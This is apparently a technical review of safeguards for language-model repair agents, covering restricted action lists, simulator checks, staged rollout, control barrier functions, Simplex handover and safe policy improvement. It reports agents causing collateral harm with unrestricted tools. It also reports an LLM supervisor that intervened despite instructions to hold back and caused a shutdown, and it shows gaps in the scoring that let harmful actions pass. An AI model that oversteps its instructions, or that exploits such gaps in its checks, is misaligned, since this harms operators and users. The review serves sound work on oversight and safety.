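Undo, locks and crash recovery all deal with actions that have already changed the system. Blocking a harmful action before it runs spares the users who would have suffered until someone reversed it, but it is hard to know in advance which actions will do harm. Bindschaedler addresses this by limiting what an agent can ask for, while GuardedAct, built by Cai and colleagues, tries each repair in a simulator first.

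### A short list of permitted actions

Bindschaedler has the agent submit a plan instead of typing commands. The plan can use only seven actions: restart a service, drain traffic away from it, restore that traffic, cut off calls to an unstable dependency, limit incoming requests, change the number of copies of a service, or return to the previous configuration. He compares this to a database, which accepts queries but doesn't let applications write to its memory.

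Each action in the plan has a type, a named target and a few parameters, such as the number of copies to add. Before the small trusted program executes the plan, it checks that the agent has permission for each action, that every target is within the scope of the incident, and that every action has a way to recover from failure. The program also looks for conflicts with other repairs and limits how often the agent can act.

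If a plan fails, the program returns the reason in a fixed format (for example, that the cart service is out of scope), and the agent can revise the plan up to three times. Another language-model agent, the verifier, then reviews the accepted plan and can still reject it. Bindschaedler assumes that agents make mistakes but are not malicious, and leaves out attacks that manipulate the agent's prompt or falsify the measurements.

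### Which services a repair may touch

The idea of limiting a repair's scope goes back to Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot* (2004). On a test auction site, they restarted only the faulty component. This cured most of the failures that a full reboot would have cured, and did so about ten times faster. They could read the boundaries between components from a fixed description of the application. Microservices have no such fixed boundaries, so Bindschaedler infers them from traces, which record the path each request takes through the services:

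1. Build a map of which service calls which, using recent traces.
2. Start at the failing service and follow its calls to the services it depends on.
3. Treat services that call one another in a loop as one unit, because they have to restart together.
4. Cap the group at 30 services and flag larger groups for a person to review.
5. Restart dependencies before their callers, and drain any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it.

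Suppose a checkout service fails. It calls the payment service, and the payment and fraud-check services call each other, so the recovery group contains all three. Payment and fraud check restart together, and then checkout restarts. If the agent also proposes restarting the search service, which is outside the group, the trusted program rejects the proposal.

The calculation is fast enough for an emergency. On the Alibaba data, 99 percent of groups each took no more than 21 milliseconds to calculate. On a test application with a known call map, every service in the inferred groups belonged there, but the groups left out 6 percent of the true dependencies.

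Missing links are the more dangerous error, and they become common when a company records only some of its traces. A sample of half the traces shows only 46 percent of the links. A service with 30 callers would appear to have about 14, and the trusted program would let the agent restart it without draining it first. The program cannot detect the mistake because it does not check the map.

### Harm with and without the restrictions

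Bindschaedler compared three agents, counting a sustained rise in latency or errors as harm. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Agent | Simulated incidents (100 per agent) | Live social network | Live hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted command-line tools | 77% | 90% of 30 (74 to 98%) | Not tested |
| Seven actions, trusted program | 24% | 0% of 30 (0 to 12%) | Not tested |
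| Seven actions, trusted program, verifier | 4% | 0% of 50 (0 to 7%) | 0% of 10 (0 to 31%) |

The difference in the live tests, 27 harmful incidents out of 30 against none, is far too large to be chance. Another hundred incidents across five types of fault also produced no harm. The agents ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the 90 percent harm rate may not apply to current models with the same tools.

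The zeros from the live applications are harder to extend to a large system. With only ten and eight services, those applications could not have a service with more than 20 callers or a group that reached 30, so neither the draining rule nor the cap can have had any effect. In the simulated incidents, which used the call patterns of Alibaba's much larger system, the restricted agent did harm in 24 percent of cases.

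Bindschaedler attributes the higher simulated rates to deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how harm spreads. Those assumptions could explain why the rate was 24 percent in simulation and zero in the live test. They don't explain why the unrestricted agent did more harm live than in simulation, although that gap is small enough to be chance. For an operator with thousands of services, the simulated rate may be a better guide to the risk than the live one.

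The simulation also weakens the claim that safety doesn't depend on trusting the agents. The fixed restrictions lowered harm from 77 to 24 percent, but the verifier, itself a language model, lowered it further to 4 percent.

This checking and planning causes the 13-second delay described earlier, which more than doubled the outage for services that Kubernetes restarts quickly. For services that receive outside traffic, where a failure takes longer to trigger the automatic restart, the agent was slightly faster, taking 73.4 seconds compared with 75.1 for the automatic restart. The harm rates don't include the delay because the definition of harm covers only services that get worse.

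### Trying the repair in a simulator

GuardedAct also restricts the agent to a list of five actions. The language model reads a diagnosis and proposes several candidate actions in order of preference. The simulator has a simple stand-in for each service and projects the effects of each candidate over the next minute.

Cai and colleagues then calculate the blast radius B of action a:

*B(a) = sum of w(s) × p(s | a), over all services s within three calls of the target*

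Here w is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the service is degraded. A second formula combines the blast radius with how easily someone could reverse the action:

*RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))*

RC stands for rollback confidence. B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the incident, and r is the reversibility rating for the type of action: 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct runs the action automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

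Suppose the agent proposes restarting a payment service. In the simulation, the restart degrades checkout (traffic 0.8) for half the minute and order history (0.4) for a quarter of it, but doesn't degrade email receipts (0.2). The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. If no other candidate has a larger blast radius, the restart's score is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and it goes to a person. Limiting requests, with a blast radius of 0.25, would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725 and run automatically.

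Suppose the model adds a very harmful repair to its list, such as draining a busy database, with a blast radius of 2. The restart's score becomes 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775, so GuardedAct runs it without asking anyone. The restart is as disruptive as before, and its score changed only because it is now compared with a worse option.

The formula also lets every configuration rollback through. Since B can't exceed B_max, a rollback always scores at least 0.90, even if the simulator predicts that it will bring down every service. *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's repair agents by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, warns that going back to an old software release after dozens of changes in quick succession may also remove bug fixes and security patches.

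A fixed limit on the blast radius would close both gaps. GuardedAct already labels each action low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those from 50 past incidents, but its decision formula doesn't use the label. An operator could require a person's approval for any action labelled high risk.

### Results of the simulator tests

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a social network application, 100 times each, for 500 trials.

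| | Language model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Typed actions, no simulator | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

GuardedAct recovered more often than the model acting directly and caused about a fifth as much damage. Simulation took an average of 8.2 seconds per action. Collateral damage is measured as a share of services, so an average of 5.2 percent could mean that most repairs damaged one or two services, or that most damaged none and a few damaged many, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator.

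Typed actions alone still caused 14.2 percent collateral damage, although Bindschaedler saw no harm from typed actions on a version of the same application. His agents also had to pass the scope checks, which may explain much of the difference. But the experiments used different action lists, faults and definitions of harm, so comparing them doesn't show how much the scope checks contributed.

Raising the threshold for automatic action reduces harm, but it also reduces recovery:

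| Threshold | Recovery | Harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | Below 4% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 82% | Below 4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | Below 2% | 80% |

It is unclear how much of the recovery was automatic. At a threshold of 0.9, 80 percent of actions went to a person, yet 65 percent of trials recovered. Either people carried out many of the repairs, or GuardedAct went on to a candidate lower on the list. Cai and colleagues don't say which. They also don't explain how a person could have reviewed a third of the actions at the default threshold when the mean recovery time was about a minute.

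Two other results are also hard to reconcile. With the threshold at 0.3, nearly every action ran automatically and recovery was 94 percent. But removing the threshold cut recovery by 14 to 20 points from GuardedAct's normal level, to roughly 70 percent. Both can be true only if the 5 percent of actions that the 0.3 threshold still held back cause most of the damage.

### Five checks in a chemical plant

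*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is an independent comparison on a different kind of system, a simulated plant that makes acetone. It gave language-model agents 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of them. The agents could issue only a few types of command, such as starting a spare pump or changing a target level. The experiments varied how the system checked each command before running it. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown.

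| Check | GPT-5 nano, may act every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, acts on new alarms | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules on evidence and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once per scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns means little. The written rules clearly helped the smallest model, Llama, possibly because filling in the required record guided it toward a usable command. A second opinion from the same model did not reliably help, which is a reason to be cautious about the verifier's good results in Bindschaedler's simulation.

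The simulator used to check repairs was an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the simulator worked, which took almost three minutes per decision in one set of runs. Even with these advantages, checking repairs in simulation did not reduce shutdowns for three of the four models when they acted only on new alarms. A check can only choose among the repairs an agent proposes, and in four of the scenarios no single action the researchers evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits.

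A list of permitted actions can't stop an agent from making a failure worse with a permitted command. In one scenario, a tank was leaking, and an agent without further checks lowered the tank's target level. The command was valid and within its limits, but it made the plant draw liquid out faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened. With the simulation check, the agent reduced production instead and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

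### Dry runs and staged rollout

A dry run takes less work than a simulation. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the platform processes the request as usual, fills in default values, validates the result and applies the cluster's policies, but doesn't save the change. The agent in STRATUS is instructed to do a dry run whenever it can. A dry run catches a misspelled field or a forbidden setting, but it would not have caught the wrong port number in the social network example, because that number was a valid port.

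At Google, agents send their repairs through a gateway called Actus. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. If the risk seems high, it sends the request to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's agent has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how often it caused harm.

Staged rollout tests the repair on the real system, a small part at a time. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage that occurred after a change that was not staged. On December 5, 2025, its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. The change was incompatible with an internal testing tool, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and customers who account for about 28 percent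 of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors for 25 minutes.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company now releases most configuration changes in steps, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. In one of its systems, customers on the free plan receive them first.

Staged rollout can keep a bad repair from reaching every server, but the first group is still harmed and the repair there has to be undone. Staging also delays a good repair. If an agent repairs 1, 10, 50 and then 100 percent of the servers and watches each step for five minutes, the last half of the servers keep failing for an extra 15 minutes.

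### Prevention compared with undo

Undo lets an agent attempt more kinds of repair than a fixed list of actions does. In the hotel-booking run, STRATUS added six storage definitions. None of Bindschaedler's seven actions could have created them, and a configuration rollback could have restored them only if an earlier version had contained them. An organisation would have to add in advance an action for creating them.

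| | Typed actions | Simulation | Undo under TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Actions on the list, within scope | Actions the simulator can model | Any command with an undo |
| What has to be right | The call map, the action definitions, the trusted program | The simulator, the call map, the scoring formula | The severity score, the checkpoint, exclusive access |
| Harm that gets through | A permitted action in the wrong situation | Effects outside the model or after its time limit | Harm before the undo finishes, and damage the score misses |

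Chen and colleagues object that preventive checks can't catch side effects that appear only after an action runs. But TNR's commit test can miss such effects too, as with the aggressive retry settings described earlier.

The two approaches work well together, as Bindschaedler suggests. A system could reject repairs that are out of scope, simulate the rest, and undo those that still go wrong. Combining them adds less protection if all the layers use the same measurements. When a service sends no traces and has no alerts, the call map, the simulator and the severity score will all fail to detect damage to it.

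If the trusted program is correct, typed actions guarantee that the agent never runs an action that is off the list or outside the inferred scope, whatever the language model proposes. The claim that the permitted actions do no harm rests only on experiments. Those experiments found zero harmful incidents out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 7 percent, and that limit applies only to incidents like the ones tested.

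A repair method with a good record can fail as soon as conditions change. Cloudflare's engineers used an emergency killswitch to switch off the testing tool. They had used it in several earlier incidents, and this time they followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied it to that type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

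## Guarantees for systems that cannot be rolled back

A repair agent can often return a software service to an earlier version, but it can't undo current that has flowed through a power grid, a reaction that has taken place in a chemical plant or a drug that has entered a patient's blood. Transactional No-Regression allows hidden increases in severity during a repair because undo can reverse them afterwards. Where undo isn't possible, the guarantee has to hold at every moment of the repair.

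### Closing the breaker on a fallen tree

Suppose a storm drops a tree on a power line. Protective relays detect the fault and open the breakers at both ends, and 4,000 homes lose power. An agent restoring power to the area finds a dead line with no reported damage and closes a breaker to re-energize it. Because the tree is still on the line, a current many times the normal level flows through the fault until the relays open the breaker again a fraction of a second later.

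The breaker is open again, as it was at the checkpoint, but the current may have burned through the line, started a fire or killed someone who was clearing the tree. The dip in voltage may also have disconnected generators elsewhere, leaving far more than 4,000 homes without power. Utilities sometimes re-energize a line without knowing whether the fault has gone, because many faults on overhead lines, such as lightning flashes, clear by themselves. If the fault remains, reopening the breaker cannot reverse the damage already done.

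Researchers test agents for this job in simulators, where actions can be undone. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) let a group of language-model agents reconnect customers, repair a line, close a switch that opens another route, or start a local generator. The agents try several plans on a copy of the simulated network, carry out only the first action of the best one, and then plan again. On the largest test network, they restored more priority-weighted load than a conventional search method, by 3.23 to 2.47 after ten actions and 4.63 to 4.47 after fifteen.

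If an action overloads a line or pushes a voltage outside 95 to 105 percent of its normal value, the simulator undoes the action and deducts a penalty. On a real grid, the overload would already have happened. The simulator calculates voltages and line loads from a model of the network, so it can't detect hazards missing from that model, such as a tree.

### A violation that can only shrink

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has a rule that does not depend on undoing actions. Suppose the agent leaves the damaged line alone and supplies the homes by another route. Heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start at once, and the voltage drops to 91 percent of normal, below the lower limit of 95 percent. A controller must then raise it with power from a large battery.

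The rule uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the system is inside its safe region. Here h is the voltage minus 95, in percentage points. It is positive when the voltage is safe, zero at the limit and negative below it, so it starts at −4. In the theory that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) survey in *Control Barrier Functions*, the controller may choose any action that satisfies a condition on how fast h changes. The simplest version is:

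*dh/dt ≥ −γh*

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. While h is positive, the voltage may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears the limit, and at the limit it may not fall at all. When h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the voltage has to rise. With γ = 0.5 per second and h = −4, it must rise by at least 2 points per second. Solving the inequality gives a limit on the violation at every later time:

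*h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt)*

After two seconds, h is at least −4 × e^(−1), or about −1.47, so the voltage is at least 93.53 percent. The violation shrinks throughout. Requiring this of every repair would forbid the good software upgrade described earlier, which raises severity before lowering it.

This limit approaches zero but never reaches it, so the rule sets no deadline for returning to safety. *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline by aiming for a point inside the safe region. The controller applies the rule to h − r, where r is a margin. With a margin of 1 point, it aims for 96 percent and is certain to pass 95 percent within 3.2 seconds.

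| Time | Lowest possible voltage, no margin | Lowest possible voltage, margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 91% | 91% |
| 2 seconds | 93.53% | 94.16% |
| 4 seconds | 94.46% | 95.32% |
| 10 seconds | 94.97% | 95.97% |

Engineers have long used a related tool, the Lyapunov function, to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. The energy of a swinging pendulum behaves much like this, because friction reduces it until the pendulum hangs still. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that a barrier function supplies a Lyapunov function V for the safe region as a whole. V equals −h outside the region and zero inside it. It is the size of the violation and has the same role as severity in Transactional No-Regression.

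Inside the safe region, a controller based on a Lyapunov function built around one ideal voltage would keep pushing the system toward that value. The barrier rule lets the voltage move freely as long as it doesn't cross the limit, so the controller can also be designed for other goals, such as saving the battery.

Ames and colleagues associate barrier functions with safety properties and Lyapunov functions with liveness properties. For a system that starts outside its safe region, the barrier inequality provides some of both, since the violation never grows (safety) and shrinks toward zero (liveness). Transactional No-Regression guarantees only that the violation never grows. The barrier rule guarantees both because it assumes that an adequate action exists at every moment and that the controller can compute it.

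### An accurate model

To pick an action that satisfies the rule, the controller has to predict how each action will change h. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates a recovery from h = −1.35 when some of the system's parameters are unknown. A controller given the true values reached safety in 0.64 seconds. One that estimated them and left a margin for error took 0.53 seconds and stayed safe. A third controller, which left no margin, entered the safe region after 0.71 seconds but left it again and finished the five-second test at h = −5.32, about four times as far outside as it started.

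Errors in grid models have similar effects. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests each proposed grid action in a model of the network before releasing it. When the model matched the simulated grid, the check stopped all 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. When the lines' actual capacity was 20 percent lower than in the model, the rate of unsafe acceptance rose to 30 percent.

Utilities' records can be wrong too. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied requests to let groups of solar plants feed more power into a local grid, which raises the voltage. Most such grids have three phases (separate supply circuits), and records sometimes list a plant on the wrong one. When the records contained this mistake, a model-based check approved 42 percent of the unsafe requests.

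Xia cut this to 12 percent by having the check also read customers' electricity meters and make a trial step. In the trial step, the check applied a quarter or half of the change and compared the meters' response with the prediction. With these additions, the check rejected 22 percent of safe requests even when the records were correct, although Xia had deliberately set all the requests close to the limit.

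A trial step can partly substitute for undo, because a small change can do only limited harm. But the response to a small change is hard to tell from measurement noise. In a later test with language-model agents, 44 of the 135 settings that the check approved after a quarter step were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half step. Some of that gap may be because the check used the quarter step in harder cases, when there was little room below the limit. A partial step is impossible for the line under the tree, because a breaker is either open or closed.

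### Bounded disturbances

The controller must also know how hard outside events can push against it. Suppose customers switch on more appliances than expected, which can pull the voltage down by up to 0.5 points per second. The guarantee then weakens to:

*dh/dt ≥ −γh − 0.5*

With γ = 0.5, this ensures only that h approaches −1 or better, so the voltage could settle at 94 percent. That is an improvement on the starting value of 91, but if the voltage had started at 94.8 percent, it could fall to nearly 94 even though the controller followed the rule exactly. The no-regression guarantee therefore fails for small violations. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, under bounded disturbances, the system is certain to approach only a region larger than the original safe one, and that this region grows with the disturbance.

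A higher γ reduces the shortfall. At γ = 2, the voltage would settle no lower than 94.75 percent. But the controller would have to raise the voltage by 8 percentage points per second at the start, and the battery may not be able to supply enough power for that.

### Enough control left in a damaged system

Suppose the storm has also damaged the battery, so it can raise the voltage by only 1.5 points per second. At h = −4, no action satisfies the rule with γ = 0.5. The designer can lower γ to 0.375 and accept a slower recovery. But if demand lowers the voltage faster than the battery can raise it, no action satisfies the rule for any positive γ, and the violation grows whatever the controller does.

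A deadline makes this harder. With a margin of 1 point, the voltage must rise by 2.5 points per second at the start instead of 2. Li, Chen and colleagues give conditions for checking in advance that the equipment can take the required action at every step without exceeding its limits. So far their method covers only quantities whose rate of change the controller affects directly. For example, a motor's force changes a vehicle's speed directly, but changes its position only through the speed.

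The acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated gives an example of how control can be lost. The four faults for which they found no single action that worked all involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the distillation column back into liquid. When vapour arrives faster than the condenser can handle it, the pressure rises until the plant shuts down. A controller can open the cooling-water valve, but once the valve is fully open, the controller can't use it to increase the cooling any further.

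An agent may not know which equipment still works. A device can acknowledge a command without carrying it out, and its confirmation can get lost. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts a physical action as done only when a measurement confirms its effect, and allows a repeat only when there is good evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Handing over control in time

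The barrier rule restricts every action the controller takes. The Simplex architecture instead lets an unverified advanced controller run the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The advanced controller could be a language-model agent, since the guarantee requires no proof about it.

The decision module has to hand over to the trusted controller before the system breaks a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and as recoverable if, in addition, the trusted controller could take over from there and keep the system within those limits from then on. The handover has to happen while the state is still recoverable.

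*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground by taking over from the pilot, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. Suppose this manoeuvre needs 300 metres of height, the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, and the monitor checks twice a second. The aircraft loses 50 metres between checks, so the system must take over if a check finds it below 350 metres. At 200 metres, the aircraft is still in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent a crash.

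The guarantee holds only if the system begins in a recoverable state, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states explicitly. An operator calls in a repair agent because something has already failed, so the system may not meet this condition when the agent starts. With the voltage at 91 percent, the grid isn't even in an admissible state. Simplex in its usual form gives no guarantee from such a state, although a trusted controller that follows the barrier rule might still restore the voltage.

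Damage can also shrink the set of recoverable states. An aircraft that has lost an engine may need 500 metres to pull up, but a decision module designed for an undamaged aircraft would still wait until 350 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable region. After a failure, that description is likely to be out of date.

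Simplex works best when the trusted controller has a safe state it can put the system in. A chemical plant, for example, can shut down. The simulated acetone plant has eleven automatic protective functions that the agent can't bypass. Without an agent, the 18 shutdowns cost an estimated $399,000, but a shutdown protects the equipment and the people near it. A doctor has no equivalent of a shutdown. A grid operator can protect equipment by disconnecting customers, but that is the harm restoration is meant to end.

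### Language models above ordinary controllers

Recent work on using language models to control physical systems mostly keeps the final decision away from the model. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes recovery actions and a separate program checks each one. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) likewise bases its safety argument on fixed rules outside the model. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimization program chooses which grid sensors to restore, and the language model only explains the choice to the operators.

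According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), most earlier grid agents relied on the results of power-system software without a separate verification step. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system whose agents detect and repair violations of grid limits, and presents it as exploratory rather than production-ready.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested how much a simulation check can guarantee. A language model supervised the ordinary automatic controllers of a simulated chemical plant. It could change their targets, switch on additional control loops or start an approved procedure, but it couldn't move a valve directly. Before most changes, a simulator ran the next six hours twice, once with the change and once without. The check rejected any change that would cause a shutdown, bring one forward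 or further reduce an already thin margin of pressure or temperature. The simulator was given the plant's exact state and the current disturbance, which would not be available for a real plant.

The plant shut down in 15 of 39 runs with basic automatic control alone, and in 3 of 156 runs with the language models. With a full set of conventional automatic controls, it had no shutdowns in 39 runs and produced 6 to 14 percent more than it did with the language models. Those controls were tuned for this particular plant, so the comparison is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has prepared for.

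One of the three shutdowns would not have happened without the model. The feed composition was varying at random, which the basic controllers could handle. The model, GLM-5.2, diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes in under six hours, all of which the check approved. Together, the changes caused slow swings in the liquid levels, and one vessel drained to its shutdown level about seven hours after the last change.

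The check missed this for at least two reasons. It covered only the next six hours, and the shutdown came later. It also used the stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out harm that earlier changes were already going to cause. The choice of measurements may also have contributed, because the check required minimum margins for pressure and temperature but not for liquid levels, and the liquid level in the same vessel triggered all three shutdowns.

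The most capable configuration avoided a shutdown in all 39 runs, with or without the check. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help, despite instructions to hold back. Alhazmi proposes testing whole sequences of changes together, and adding a rule that blocks changes whenever the plant is expected to stay within its limits by itself. In a small pilot, the share of the time that the model could manage the plant without handing over to a person fell from 100 to 41 percent under a cautious rule of this kind.

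### Guarantees from past cases

When nobody has a good enough model, records of past cases can support a weaker guarantee. Safe policy improvement begins with a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that is already in use, such as the operators' current procedure. From records of how it performed, an algorithm computes a new policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the guarantee as:

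*Pr(V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ) > 1 − δ*

V is a policy's expected performance, ζ is the margin and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong because the records happen to be misleading. Suppose performance is the percentage of customers reconnected within an hour, with ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05. The operator can then be more than 95 percent confident that the new policy's average is at most 2 percentage points below the old one's.

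The guarantee covers only average performance, so a policy that restores power faster in 999 storms but blacks out a region in the thousandth could still satisfy it. An average can also hide an increase in one kind of harm behind a decrease in another. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) addresses this second problem by requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the old one on each of several objectives, again with high probability. The paper applies the method to sepsis treatment, in which doctors choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier condition to try another dose, but they can learn from other patients' records.

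These algorithms change the old policy only cautiously where they have little data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method that counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy does whatever the old one did.

For rare failures, there are nearly always too few records for the algorithm to change anything. Suppose the threshold is 50 recorded attempts, and operators have tried a certain action on a certain kind of fault once in every 5,000 restorations. The algorithm would need records of about 250,000 restorations before it could change how often that action is used on that fault. If operators have never tried the action, more records of what they do won't help. In these cases the new policy is no worse than the old one because the two are identical, even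 though operators might most want an improvement here.

Precise estimates take even longer. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, estimating an action's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 trials. If the failure happens four times a year, collecting that many records would take about 185 years, and the grid would change many times over in that period. Smaller samples can easily miss rare disasters. If an action causes a disaster once in every thousand uses, there is about a 61 percent chance that 500 records of it will contain none.

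Researchers have run into the same limits. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found that one group of methods claimed to be provably safe was not. They corrected the methods, but the new guarantees needed huge amounts of data to be useful in practice. *Deep SPI* (2025) adds that the classical guarantees have to hold for every combination of situation and action, and a complex system's records are unlikely to contain them all. One remedy is to use known structure to treat records from one situation as evidence about similar ones.

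Engineers can simulate a rare failure thousands of times, but the resulting guarantee applies only to the simulator. If every simulated power line works again once its status changes to "repaired", an agent could pass all the statistical tests and still close the breaker on a real line with a fallen tree on it.

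## Does the ability to undo help agents repair more?

Chen and colleagues argue that undo makes a repair agent more effective as well as safer, because it lets the agent make more attempts. They tested the claim in 2025 by running STRATUS on two benchmarks. Undo tripled the number of successful repairs on one benchmark and had no effect on the other.

### AIOpsLab: nine repairs against three

The benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, both run a test application on Kubernetes, inject a fault and let an agent work on the live system. AIOpsLab sets separate problems for detection, localization, diagnosis and repair. Its 13 repair problems include wrong network ports, missing database permissions and a service set to run zero copies. Chen and colleagues used 18 repair problems from ITBench. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, a repair passes in AIOpsLab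 if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears.

Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS on AIOpsLab, all with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The full version undoes each failed attempt and retries from the original faulty state, up to nine times. The second version retries from whatever state the last attempt left behind, and the third gets a single attempt. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

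| Version | Repaired, of 13 | 95% confidence interval | Mean time per problem | Mean cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 | 42 to 87% | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 8 to 50% | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| Single attempt | 2 | 4 to 42% | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |

If undo made no difference, a gap as large as nine against three would still occur about one time in 20. The best estimate of the benefit is 46 percentage points, but anything from 8 to 70 fits the data.

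Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did. Chen and colleagues suggest that each failed attempt makes the system harder to repair. Undo could help much more by giving every attempt a clean start. A single attempt succeeded about 15 percent of the time, and if every fresh attempt had that chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the true figure should be lower, and STRATUS reached 69 percent with undo. It retried at least once on more than 80 percent of the problems, and five or more times on over 30 percent.

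Undo also saved money compared with retrying from a damaged state. Including spending on failures, each successful repair cost an average of $1.27 with undo and $4.03 without it. A single attempt was cheapest, at $1.06 per repair, but it left 11 of the 13 problems unsolved. The full version spent an average of 26 minutes on each of the four problems it couldn't solve and 8 minutes on each of the others. Its hotel-booking run with the missing storage definitions succeeded but cost $6.70, more than half the total for all 13 problems.

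There is reason to doubt that undo lets the agent solve six more of the 13 problems. The main results used a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a language model's output least random. At four higher temperatures, the full version, which includes undo, solved 33 to 56 percent of the problems. Changing a setting unrelated to undo therefore lowered the success rate by 13 to 36 percentage points.

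The other reason is that AIOpsLab's own reference agent, which has no undo, solved six of the 13 problems with the same model, twice as many as STRATUS solved without undo. Chen and colleagues built STRATUS around undo, so removing it may have hurt STRATUS more than lacking undo hurts an agent designed without it.

### ITBench: nine repairs either way

On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 71 percent). With a single attempt, it solved 2 of 18 (3 to 33 percent). Retrying clearly helped, but adding undo did not increase the number of problems solved. The average time was about 29 minutes with or without undo, and undo raised the average cost per problem from $5.13 to $6.11.

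Chen and colleagues attribute this to the eight problems that STRATUS could solve just by restarting pods. About 15 percent of its actions in those problems deleted pods that Kubernetes replaces automatically. Another 44 percent of the commands that changed the system were mistakes that STRATUS could easily spot and correct on its next attempt, such as giving a service the name of a program image that doesn't exist. Setting the right name overwrites the wrong one, so STRATUS doesn't need to undo the mistake first.

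The explanation is plausible, and it limits what the ITBench result can show. Leaving out the restarts, STRATUS had one success in 18, so the benchmark barely tested undo on lasting faults. But the result is also a reason for caution about AIOpsLab, because restarts and corrected settings are common repairs in real operations too, and undo adds little to them. The value of undo depends on how often a failed attempt leaves damage that the next attempt doesn't overwrite, and neither benchmark measured that.

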